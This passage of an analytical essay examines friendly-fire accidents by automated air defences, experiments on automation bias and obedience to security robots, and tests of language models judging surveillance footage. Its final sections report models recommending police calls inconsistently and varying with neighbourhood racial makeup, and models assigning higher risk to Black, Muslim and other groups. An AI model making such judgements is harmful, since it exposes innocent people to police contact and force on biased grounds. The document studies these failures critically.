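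The calculation is rough, because many flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several. But friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so a detector had to be almost perfect for most of its shots to be right, and Patriot was still wrong in 2 of 11. The Defense Science Board draws the same conclusion from the millions of chances Patriot had to observe a friendly aircraft. A company guarding a car park with a much weaker detector faces similar or worse odds.

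According to Hawley, Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a missed warhead could destroy a city, and few friendly aircraft would be at risk. But Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among airliners and returning jets. The Army at first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Its use became normal after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army was pleased with the results. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft even then.

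The inquiries recommended changes to both the equipment and how people operate it. The British review recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for repairing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing data better between radars, and giving operators more control over major actions. Hawley's team recommended rethinking the operators' role and training them for much longer. Hawley quotes an Army board that thought Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such basic training.

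Immediately after the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that approval would often take longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from the war. The rule did no visible harm because, by luck, Iraq fired no more missiles. A very strict approval rule can look harmless as long as no real attack comes.

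Hawley reports that by 2017 trainees were learning to question the system's labels, and the Army had added oversight to the decision to fire. But training was not much longer, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

### The gun on USS Jarrett

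Warships carry the Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar, as a last defence against missiles. On 25 February 1991, Iraqi forces fired anti-ship missiles at a group of ships off Kuwait that included the battleship USS Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses a missile's radar. Jarrett's Phalanx reportedly locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit Missouri, two or three miles away, but killed nobody.

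People often cite this as a case of a gun firing by itself, and it probably was. The usual source is a later US Defense Department investigation of exposure to depleted uranium, the metal in the gun's ammunition. It describes the gun as being in "automatic target-acquisition mode", which means it was set to find targets and lock on to them. That doesn't strictly mean the gun also opened fire without a sailor's command, although a Phalanx can do both. Because the investigation was about uranium exposure, it is poor evidence on how long the crew had, whether anyone tried to stop the gun, or what the Navy changed afterwards.

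Mistaking chaff for a target is the more understandable error, because chaff is designed to look like a target on radar. An IFF check does not help, because chaff cannot reply to it. The larger failure was that the gun fired with a friendly ship in the line of fire. A patrol robot that fires at a misidentified object could likewise hit someone standing behind it.

Official descriptions of the Phalanx differ on what the operator does. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) quote a British minister who told Parliament in 2014 that a person must authorise weapons release even for the Phalanx. They also cite British military doctrine, which describes the gun as able to destroy incoming rockets automatically within narrow limits. The two statements are consistent only if "authorise" includes switching on the automatic mode, in which case the operator gives permission in advance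 and may not see the target before the gun fires.

### Twenty-eight systems and a nominal operator

Bode and Watts, two scholars of international relations, catalogued 28 air-defence systems operated by at least 60 states and closely studied four that had brought down the wrong aircraft. They argue that decades of small upgrades have left operators with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". The operator has little to do until something goes wrong, and then has seconds to understand the software, what is in the air and the rules of engagement. They also argue that human control has become "meaningless" in some targeting decisions, and that the world has come to accept this without openly debating it.

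Several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The Russian S-400, a long-range system, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once, too many for anyone to weigh the evidence about them in that time.

But those speeds show how fast the systems can act in automatic mode, and a person sometimes has longer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, about ten times the Goalkeeper's interval, and was still wrong. The case fits Bode and Watts's three conditions for real control better than it fits the argument about speed. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. The crew lacked most of this. Nobody had trained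 them on false alarms, and they could not see the wider air picture.

The catalogue is weaker on what operators normally do. It relies on makers' brochures, defence ministries and press reports. Bode and Watts warn that rules of engagement are mostly secret and that a system's automatic mode may go unused. They also support a treaty on autonomous weapons and published the study with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group. The four in-depth cases all ended in disaster and so leave out any operator who looked at a bad track and held fire, which means they can show how control fails but not how often.

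### Fast missiles and people who fired

The strongest reply to Bode and Watts is that the operator has a small role because a larger one would get people killed. They put the range of the short-range systems at around 15 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 50 seconds, and one at five times the speed of sound covers it in about nine. If six missiles arrive together, a person who must approve each shot may still be approving the second when the third missile hits the ship. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts a high degree of automation against such attacks, and warns that operators can also trust a system too little. In 2003, Patriot's interceptors stopped at least eight of the nine Iraqi missiles they engaged, and none of the nine did any damage.

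The argument that speed justifies an automatic mode is sound for missiles but much weaker for a patrol, because an intruder walking towards a sentry gun from three kilometres away gives its operator many minutes to decide. The argument applies only where the threat really is fast, and the Tornado's flight path shows that the software may misjudge its speed too.

People with full control of their weapons also shoot down the wrong aircraft, and have killed far more people this way than automatic systems have. On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian boats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after its captain decided to fire, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The US Navy's investigation suggested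 that stress had led the crew to distort what they saw to fit the attack they expected.

In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct altitude data, unlike the operators in the 2003 Patriot accidents, who believed software that had misclassified aircraft. A rule requiring the crew to check the altitude on the screen before firing might have saved the airliner. An automatic mode might also have saved it, but this is less certain because the aircraft was still flying towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings.

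The study's four cases also include Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. An Iranian general said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, needed approval to fire, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. By the general's account, the operator fired without approval when the communications link failed, and no interlock prevented the launch.

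This problem is not limited to old equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Navy found that a new watch team had just come on duty and did not know that the ship's IFF had a fault. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown, although "multiple data points" should have shown that they were friendly. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* adds that the cruiser almost hit a second jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. The Navy relieved the ship's captain the following month. The missing IFF reply closely resembles the Tornado case 21 years earlier.

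These deaths show that a human decision is not safe in itself. They do not show that automatic modes are safer, because nobody has published how many correct and incorrect decisions people and machines made under similar conditions. The people in all these cases also depended on machines for nearly everything they knew. Bode and Watts would say that this supports their claim, and it does support the milder half of it, that an operator who must approve the shot needs reliable information and some way to test it. Accident reports cannot show whether the same person would do better with the firing decision left to software.

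### Drones in Libya

In 2021 many newspapers reported that a drone had hunted down people without orders, perhaps for the first time. Their source was a report to the UN Security Council from the panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya. The panel said that forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated from around Tripoli during fighting in 2020. It said drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, had pursued and "remotely engaged" the retreating troops. It added that these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

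The passage is a claim about what the weapons could do. It did not establish that any Kargu-2 selected a target by itself in that fighting, or killed anyone while doing so. The phrase "remotely engaged" suggests that an operator was involved in at least some of the attacks. The panel also grouped the Kargu-2 with other drones, so any of them might have caused the casualties it described. STM, the manufacturer, later denied that the drone could attack a person without an operator's command, although its own marketing had advertised autonomous operation. Like Samsung's denial about the SGR-A1, STM's is weak evidence because the company was selling the weapon and facing bad publicity.

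The case is also a poor example of misidentification, because Haftar's soldiers were the attackers' intended targets. If a drone did choose them on its own, the failure, in the terms used for the airsoft building, would be that nobody approved the force. Only a log of the drone's commands could show whether that happened.

### A balloon near El Paso

In February 2026, officers of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a military laser near El Paso, Texas, at what they believed was a drone flown by a Mexican drug cartel. The laser disables an object by heating it with a focused beam. The target appears to have been a party balloon. CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers* cites several unnamed sources who said the laser brought down "at least one" balloon.

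NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) gives the clearest account of who had authority to fire. An unnamed US official said the Pentagon had permitted CBP to use the laser against a suspected cartel drone, and that CBP fired it. The military had also trained the officers. In The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology*, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem called the operation a "joint agency task force mission", a description that implies shared responsibility but doesn't identify who was responsible.

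So the Pentagon allowed the laser's use and CBP fired it. The reports do not identify who approved firing at that particular object, or make clear whether the Pentagon reviewed that decision or had only given general permission. None of them suggests that the laser fired by itself. The case therefore belongs with USS Vincennes rather than USS Jarrett, because people decided to fire at an object they had misidentified. This account comes from anonymous officials. The government said publicly that a cartel drone had entered US airspace and that the threat had been "neutralized". Veronica Escobar, the local member of Congress, said this did not match what she had been told.

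The officers had some reason to expect a drone. Officials told Congress that sensors had detected more than 27,000 of them within 500 metres of the southern border in the second half of 2024, or about 150 a day. But a drone is not necessarily a threat. A terrorism researcher told CBS News that cartels fly them mainly for surveillance and had not used armed ones inside the United States. The officers could also have watched the object for longer without losing the chance to hit it, because a balloon drifts on the wind and a laser reaches its target almost instantly.

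The greatest disruption came from the airspace closure that followed the shot. According to The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls civilian air traffic, knew that CBP might use the laser during a ten-day window, but CBP didn't tell it about the shot. The FAA was worried about a beam near airliners and closed the airspace over El Paso, initially for ten days. It lifted the closure within hours, but medical flights had already diverted to a city 45 miles away. Whatever check CBP made covered only whether the object was a drone, and nobody with a view of the other aircraft had to approve the shot.

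The lasers stayed in use and led the FAA to close Texas airspace a second time within the month. By March, the FAA and the Pentagon had agreed to test them in New Mexico (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). In late August, a military task force brought down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley, but officials did not at first say whose airspace the drones were in (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*). By September, the military claimed it had brought down 11 drones in under two weeks and that the number of drones probing the border had fallen by 75% (CBS News, 2026, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*). The fall may be real, but the military supplied the count of its own shootdowns, and after what happened in February, a list of what it recovered from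 the ground would make that count more credible.

No published investigation from 2026 seems to cover an armed ground robot or sentry turret that fired at the wrong target unaided. The closest reports, on the crane-mounted guns in Gaza, describe human operators. CENTCOM announced on 2 March 2026 that three US F-15s had been involved in a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait and that their pilots were safe. To tell whether that case resembles the Tornado or the Vincennes incident, investigators would have to establish what the weapon's operators saw, which mode they had selected and who, if anyone, gave the order.

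## Experiments on people who approve force and people who face a robot

Experimenters can measure how often operators catch a machine's mistakes, which accident reports don't show, by giving many people the same wrong label and counting how many accept it. They can also study the people facing a patrol robot, who have to work out what it is instructing them to do and decide whether to obey. Because it would be unethical to let a robot attack a volunteer, these experiments replace part of the real situation with a picture, a film, a simulation or a harmless order.

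### Advice on an aircraft

Most earlier experiments on automation bias used small American samples. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice pictures with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

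In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. This adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read in the instructions that it either had been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and it was wrong about half the time under either description.

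Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted their first answer about half the time, and they changed their answer in a little under half of those cases.

It is less clear that they were wrong to defer. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, the average participant got 2.65 pictures out of five right, and random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who does little better than chance has good reason to follow an algorithm that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The participants also had little chance to find out how accurate the adviser was. The 23% is therefore better evidence of people's readiness to defer than of poor judgement.

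### Knowledge, confidence and difficulty

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know who defers to AI. They scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Using a model, they estimate that the chance of changing an answer after AI advice is 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this account, complete novices distrust AI, beginners trust it too readily, and experts know when to check. The estimate for experts is based on few people, because three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 and the highest score was 0.86.

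A person who seldom changes her answer may be ignoring good advice as well as bad, so Horowitz and Kahn also looked at whether each change corrected an error or created one. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. At the low end, an operator who takes the machine's advice does no better than chance.

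Confidence also mattered. Horowitz and Kahn measured it by how well participants did on practice pictures. Those who had failed every picture changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The perfect scorers changed their answer more often for a well-tested algorithm (about 20% of the time) than for one still in testing (16%), while the low scorers treated the two alike. A guard who is confident but bad at the task might reject the advice he most needs, but this experiment cannot identify such people because the practice score also measures skill.

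Participants followed the human analyst more often than the algorithm when the adviser was well tested, but they followed the algorithm more often when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a trainee analyst, because they expect the trainee to make human errors.

Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. This is the experiment's most relevant result on workload, but it is hard to interpret because "difficulty" combined the time limit with the hidden parts of the aircraft, and the harder rounds always came last, when participants may have been tired. Participants also saw only one aircraft at a time, so the result is weak evidence about an officer watching forty video feeds.

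All these effects are small. The main models explain 2% or less of the variation in who changed an answer, so a security company could not pick reliable reviewers by asking applicants how much they know about AI.

### West Point cadets

The results of a public survey may not apply to soldiers and guards, who have training. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and reported it in *What is Human in Judgment?* They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

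The most useful comparison is from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and the public in 18.2%, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in AI. Both groups probably gave up correct answers at a higher rate than this, because the figures include rounds in which a participant had already given the same wrong answer as the AI and so could not switch to it.

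The cadets also changed their answer nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. The overall rates differ between the paper's text and its summary tables, so the ratio is more reliable than the percentages. The cadets held more cautious views to begin with. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public sample agreed.

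Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably explain the difference, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% of practice pictures right against 52%, and a score from five pictures is a crude way to adjust for that. The two surveys were also three years apart. Within the combined sample, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, although the model tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed the curve in the larger survey. Military training also varies widely in what it teaches, and the Patriot crews in Iraq had been trained to trust the system.

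A second result from Kahn and colleagues is more doubtful. Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, which would make algorithm aversion (rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine) far more common than automation bias. But the figure for the public is based on 1,592 rounds, almost exactly the total number of easier rounds in which those 702 people received AI advice. It therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it, who should not be counted as averse to the algorithm because they agreed with it.

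### From aircraft to alarms

Reviewing alerts for a patrol system is harder in some ways than the task in the aircraft experiments. Participants in those experiments committed to an answer before they saw the advice, but ZeroEyes' reviewers see only flagged images, so they have no earlier judgement of their own to defend. The experiments may well understate how far a label sways such reviewers.

The advice was also wrong less often in the experiments, about half the time, whereas nearly every alarm at a busy entrance is false. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for alarms, a reviewer who has cancelled a thousand false alarms is less likely to believe the next false one, but more likely to cancel a real one. The bias would be stronger with a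 system that is nearly always right, where errors are also hardest to notice.

The experiments could not measure what people overlook when a machine gives no warning. Participants either received advice or had no chance to revise their answer, so nobody could miss a threat because the AI had not flagged it. Knightscope's software relies on withholding warnings in this way, since it closes routine alerts before anyone sees them.

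Finally, participants only had to identify the aircraft, whereas approving force also requires a separate judgement about how to respond. *Trust in the Danger Zone*, a study of people's confidence in robots' threat assessments, describes security robots that are meant to analyse a threat and also suggest options for action. An officer using such a robot may correctly doubt the label "rifle" and still accept "use Taser" from a list on her screen.

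### A checkpoint robot on film

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory has worked on a group of studies on what people think of a robot that can use force. The participants watched a film. In *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019), 200 people recruited online saw a robot at a checkpoint ask three men for identification. It admitted two of them and told the third to go to the main security facility. He looked confused and walked towards the robot, which gave a final warning. When he came closer and tried to scan his badge again, the robot announced that force was authorised and fired a bright strobe light at him. He covered his eyes and moved away.

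Nobody in the film approved the strobe. In the terms used for the airsoft building, the robot had advance permission to use it after a warning, and it treated a step forward as defiance. But a man who thinks the scanner has misread his badge has to step forward to try again, and the robot's rule cannot distinguish this attempt to comply from an attack. The strobe probably makes matters worse, since a dazzled man cannot read the instructions on the robot's screen.

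Gallimore and colleagues wrote the scene so that viewers could not tell whether the man or the robot was at fault. Viewers rated the robot's ability slightly above the midpoint of a seven-point scale (4.30 among men and 4.73 among women) and its benevolence, or concern for others, well below it (2.62 and 3.11). Women also trusted it somewhat more than men did, averaging 3.89 against 3.39. The gap between men and women was small, and the casting may partly explain it, because all three visitors were men and the robot had a male voice.

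The setting made a larger difference, and people seem most willing to accept an armed robot where they are least likely to meet one. On a five-point scale, viewers' desire to use such a robot averaged 3.46 for a military installation, 2.57 for a college campus, 2.40 for a hospital and 2.00 for the home.

Two later studies revised some of these findings. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) showed 320 people a similar film and varied the robot's reliability and stated intention. Reliability affected both trust and how trustworthy the robot seemed, while stated intention affected only how trustworthy it seemed. Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, varied how much authority the robot had to decide for itself. Their 340 participants trusted it more when its stated purpose was benevolent than when it was to protect itself, and the purpose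 appeared to matter most when the robot had discretion over how to act. In both studies, participants again preferred military use to public use.

A statement of good intentions is easy to write but does not make the robot's classifier any more accurate. If the statement alone raises trust, an operator can gain public acceptance for a robot that makes as many mistakes as before. Reliability is a better reason for trust, but a visitor at a real checkpoint usually cannot judge it until the robot has either let him in or dazzled him.

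All these ratings come from spectators. They are reasonable evidence about public opinion, and Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, used the same method with 316 people to study how personality shapes that opinion. The ratings are poor evidence about what a person at the checkpoint would understand or do. The confused man was an actor whose confusion was scripted, and Gallimore and colleagues did not check whether viewers believed that the robot could hurt anyone.

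### A gunman in virtual reality

In virtual reality, participants can at least respond to what a robot does. For *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg (2025) asked male students and staff at a university to play a school shooter. Each participant wore a headset and walked through a replica of Columbine High School in Colorado, the site of a 1999 massacre, with instructions to shoot as many simulated people as possible in five minutes. Two robots, one on each floor, were there to obstruct the shooter.

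The robots either followed the shooter at a distance of five metres or raced to where the software expected him to be five seconds later. Some only moved, some also had flashing lights and a siren, and some added puffs of smoke. The study compared five groups of 30 people:

| Robot's behaviour | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Races ahead | 32.1 |
| Races ahead, lights and siren | 29.2 |
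| Follows, lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Races ahead, lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The most aggressive combination reduced the number of victims by 46.6%. Smoke probably accounted for most of that reduction. Adding it to a robot that already had lights and a siren cut the number of victims by 36%, whereas adding lights and a siren to a bare robot made no clear difference. When both robots gave off smoke, there was also no clear difference between racing ahead and following. With all the robot groups combined, the reduction was 25.5%, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after McClurg corrected for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.057).

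In the most effective condition, participants spent only about a tenth of their time looking at the robot, which suggests that it helped mainly by making it hard for them to see, and less by drawing their attention. A verbal challenge would presumably do little against someone who has already decided to kill, though the study did not test one.

The simulated robots were more capable than real ones would be. They knew where the shooter was, moved 30% faster than he walked, and had no sensor errors or delays. The experiment did not test an attacker who learns to ignore a robot or destroys it. The group without a robot also appears to come from an earlier study, so something other than the robots could explain some of the difference between that group and the others.

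McClurg defends the use of role-players by citing earlier work in which their shots, accuracy and victims were statistically similar to those of real shooters. This is some evidence that role-players shoot realistically, but much weaker evidence that they respond to a robot as a real attacker would, because the real cases included no encounters with robots. The results also exclude 13 participants who stopped because of physical discomfort and seven who stopped because of emotional discomfort.

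The larger gap for escalation is that the simulation contained no ambiguous signals. The attack began when the participant fired his first shot, and the robots never had to decide whether he was a threat. In Oviedo, the same robots would have raced towards a boy with a clarinet and filled the corridor with smoke while other pupils looked for somewhere to hide. McClurg lists false alarms and obstructed rescuers among the risks, and proposes further work on whether smoke slows an evacuation. The paper also suggests that a future robot might switch from following to confronting as the danger grows. Each robot in the experiment kept to one behaviour, so the results don't show when it should switch.

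### Orders from a physical robot

Encounters with physical robots involve much lower stakes, but people respond to the robot themselves instead of playing a role or watching others. For *Robot authority and human obedience* (2017), Siddharth Agrawal and Mary-Anne Williams placed a robot guard in front of an exit in a public building. It told people to use another exit about 30 metres away. In the more forceful version, it spread its arms and raised its body if they kept coming. They were ordinary people leaving the building, not recruited in advance, and about 60% of them obeyed.

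How aggressive people found the robot was not significantly related to whether they followed its instruction. Those who disobeyed thought it less safe and less human-like, but more responsive. The lower safety ratings may be a result of disobeying rather than a cause of it, since people filled in the questionnaire after the encounter. The robot reacted most strongly to people who walked towards it, so those who disobeyed had seen more of its arm movements than those who turned round at once.

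The experiment was small, ran on Sunday afternoons and asked people only to walk a short distance, but it gives little support to the idea that a robot should become more threatening when somebody ignores it. Other research on obedience to robots is inconsistent. In one experiment in McClurg's survey, people complied more with a robot that had greater authority, while in another they complied more with one that had less. The survey also cites Jois and Wagner's finding that people may not accept a robot's authority to punish.

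People obey humans more readily than robots. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) compared how participants responded to orders from a human experimenter and from a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 86% obeyed a human in a lab coat and 46% obeyed Nao, a small robot with a friendly voice. More participants might have obeyed a larger robot. Some argued with the robot and then did as it asked, so a person who objects may still obey.

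The experimenters also noticed that people may take an unusual order from a robot as a sign that it is malfunctioning. If a patrol robot tells a visitor with a permit for the car park to "leave this area", he may understand the order but decide that the robot is broken and the order does not apply to him, and walk on. Repeating the order more loudly gives him no reason to change his mind, and may strengthen his belief that the robot is faulty.

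### What disobedience tells the robot

These studies also give a rough measure of how often harmless people disobey, which the earlier calculation about silence had to invent. Suppose that 90% of intruders would disobey an order, whoever gives it. The table applies this to the alarm at the gate, which has a 0.94% chance of being right before anyone speaks:

| Who gives the order | Harmless people who disobey | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a threat after disobedience |
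|---|---|---|---|
| Human in a lab coat | 14% | 6.4 | 5.8% |
| Robot guard at the exit | about 40% | about 2.3 | about 2.1% |
| Small laboratory robot | 54% | 1.7 | 1.6% |

None of these reaches the 9.1% that would justify a call to the police. The numbers are only illustrative, because finishing a dull task in a laboratory is unlike obeying a guard, and people might take a robot more seriously on a site with warning signs. But the 90% probably makes the robot look better than it is, since a burglar who is ordered to leave may be glad to go.

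Harmless people disobeyed the small robot nearly four times as often as the human, so refusing the robot is weaker evidence that someone is a threat. If the same is true of patrols, a guard can learn more from a visitor's refusal by speaking through the robot's loudspeaker, and making clear that a person is talking, than by having the robot play a recording.

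## Tests of AI models that judge surveillance footage

Researchers have tested real AI models by giving them surveillance footage and comparing their answers with what it shows, whereas the experiments on automation bias used advice that researchers had invented. Most of the models tested are vision-language models, which give written answers to written questions about pictures. While a weapon detector draws a box round a shape and labels it "rifle", a vision-language model can also describe the scene, answer a question about whether it looks suspicious and suggest a response. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026), for example, proposes using one to assess threats in context and write security reports.

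### A patrol robot built on GPT-4o

*ChatGPT-powered autonomous patrol mobile robot* (Ianni Ficorilli, 2026), a master's thesis from Turin, includes the model's instruction and much of the code for a working patrol robot. The small wheeled robot patrols a corridor and an entrance hall, and every half second it sends a camera picture to GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI. In the instruction, Ficorilli tells the model that it is a security robot and asks for a one-sentence description. The sentence must start with "ALARM: PERSON DETECTED" if a person is visible, even just a pair of legs, and with "SAFE:" otherwise. If the answer contains the word "ALARM", the robot's program logs an alert with an estimated distance.

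The model doesn't judge whether anyone is dangerous. Ianni Ficorilli made that decision when he wrote the instruction, which treats a cleaner the same as a burglar. Changing "person" to "suspicious person" would leave the judgement to the model, even if nothing else in the robot changed.

The program searches for the word "ALARM" anywhere in the model's answer, so "SAFE: a corridor with a FIRE ALARM" would set it off. It logs any answer without the word as routine, even if the model has refused to analyse the picture. The reported distance can also be wrong, because the camera covers about 70 degrees and the laser reading covers only the middle 30. If a person is at the edge of the picture, the robot could correctly raise the alarm but report the distance to the wall behind him. Sending five pictures a second caught more people who walked briskly past, but didn't fix this mismatch. The account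 of the trials includes no false-alarm rate.

### A crime, or a reason to call the police?

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested what happens when the model does make the judgement. They used 928 Amazon Ring home-camera videos that residents of the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had shared on a neighbourhood app in 2019. Each video showed one person. Paid annotators classed 39% of the videos as theft or a break-in, and the rest as someone waiting at the door, leaving, or talking to the resident.

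GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet received up to ten still frames from each video, with a note that they showed an unfamiliar person near someone's home. One version of the prompt then asked "Is there a crime happening?" and the other "Should the police be called?" Jain and colleagues ran each version three times per video, which gave 2,784 responses per model to each question:

| Model | Question | Yes | No | Ambiguous | Refused |
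|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Crime? | 10 | 1,992 | 0 | 782 |
| GPT-4 | Police? | 109 | 429 | 0 | 2,246 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Crime? | 0 | 266 | 2,518 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Police? | 1,284 | 1,131 | 369 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Crime? | 337 | 1,605 | 842 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Police? | 1,237 | 317 | 1,230 | 0 |

Gemini never reported a crime but recommended calling the police 46% of the time. In one video, annotators saw a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door. GPT-4 responded that there was no crime because the person was simply standing near the door with some papers. When asked whether to call the police, it recommended doing so because the same person might be stealing mail.

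Jain and colleagues call this "norm inconsistency", but the two answers need not contradict each other. With the costs assumed earlier, a 9.1% chance of a real threat justifies a call, so a sensible guard could also say "probably not a crime, but call the police". But if the models were weighing risks this way, their recommendations should have followed the crimes fairly closely, and they didn't. Claude recommended calling the police in 43% of responses to videos without a crime and in about 47% of responses to videos with one (calculated from the totals), a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Gemini's ratio was about 1.5 (58% with a crime, 38.5% without). Both are below the credulous gate reviewer's 1.9. GPT-4's ratio was at least 3, but it answered only a fifth of the police questions.

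Some of this may reflect poor evidence rather than poor judgement by the models, because they saw a few reduced-size stills while the annotators watched the videos.

### Darkness and neighbourhood

Jain and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Night-time raised the chance of a recommendation to call the police by 33 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. For Gemini and Claude, night-time mattered more than whether the person was stealing a parcel or breaking into the house. A security company that used these models on night patrols would therefore get the most recommendations to call the police when ordinary visitors are hardest to see.

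The prompts did not mention the neighbourhood, but GPT-4's and Gemini's answers varied with its racial makeup. In the regression, both models were less likely to recommend calling the police as the share of white residents rose. The estimated drop between a neighbourhood with no white residents and an entirely white one was 31 percentage points for GPT-4 and 16 for Gemini. Claude showed no clear effect. Gemini's raw rates showed the opposite pattern for videos that contained a crime. It recommended calling the police in 64.7% of responses for majority-white areas and 51.8% elsewhere. For videos without a crime, no model's rates differed significantly between majority-white and other areas.

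The regression explains between 10% and 37% of the variation in the models' answers, so much of what influenced them is unknown. The frames may also show features that correlate with neighbourhood, such as the type of house. The models were no more likely to make a recommendation when the subject had darker skin, and Gemini was slightly less likely to. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers have paid so much attention to skin tone that they have removed that bias but not less obvious ones. Buyers who test only for the biases they expect could therefore miss others.

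All three models are long out of date. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test with models from 2025 or 2026, and a survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), still uses GPT-4's answers about the visitor as its example. *SmartHome-Bench* (2025), written partly by staff of the camera maker Wyze, uses similar footage but tests whether models detect unusual events. It found "significant limitations" in newer models tested on 1,203 home-camera videos.

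*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) is closer to the decision about involving the police. It tested how eleven models, including GPT-5.2, rated the urgency of emergency calls from written transcripts. Describing the suspect as a Black man made no overall difference in three of five scenarios. The description raised the urgency rating for five models in English in the fourth scenario and lowered it for seven in the fifth. These results are mildly reassuring about the crudest stereotype. But the transcripts state the suspect's race in words, so the audit doesn't test what a model infers from footage of, for example, a dark porch on a particular street.

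### Robots that take orders in plain language

A patrol robot built on a language model may also accept spoken or typed orders. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) first tested how such models rate people. In one prompt, the models completed a sentence in which a "security patrol officer" rates a person as low, medium or high risk from only a word or two of description. GPT-3.5 almost never chose "high", though it gave an Iraqi person about a 50% chance of that rating. Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave "high" a 40% chance on average, and at least 50% for Black, Arab, Muslim, Jewish and deaf people, among others.

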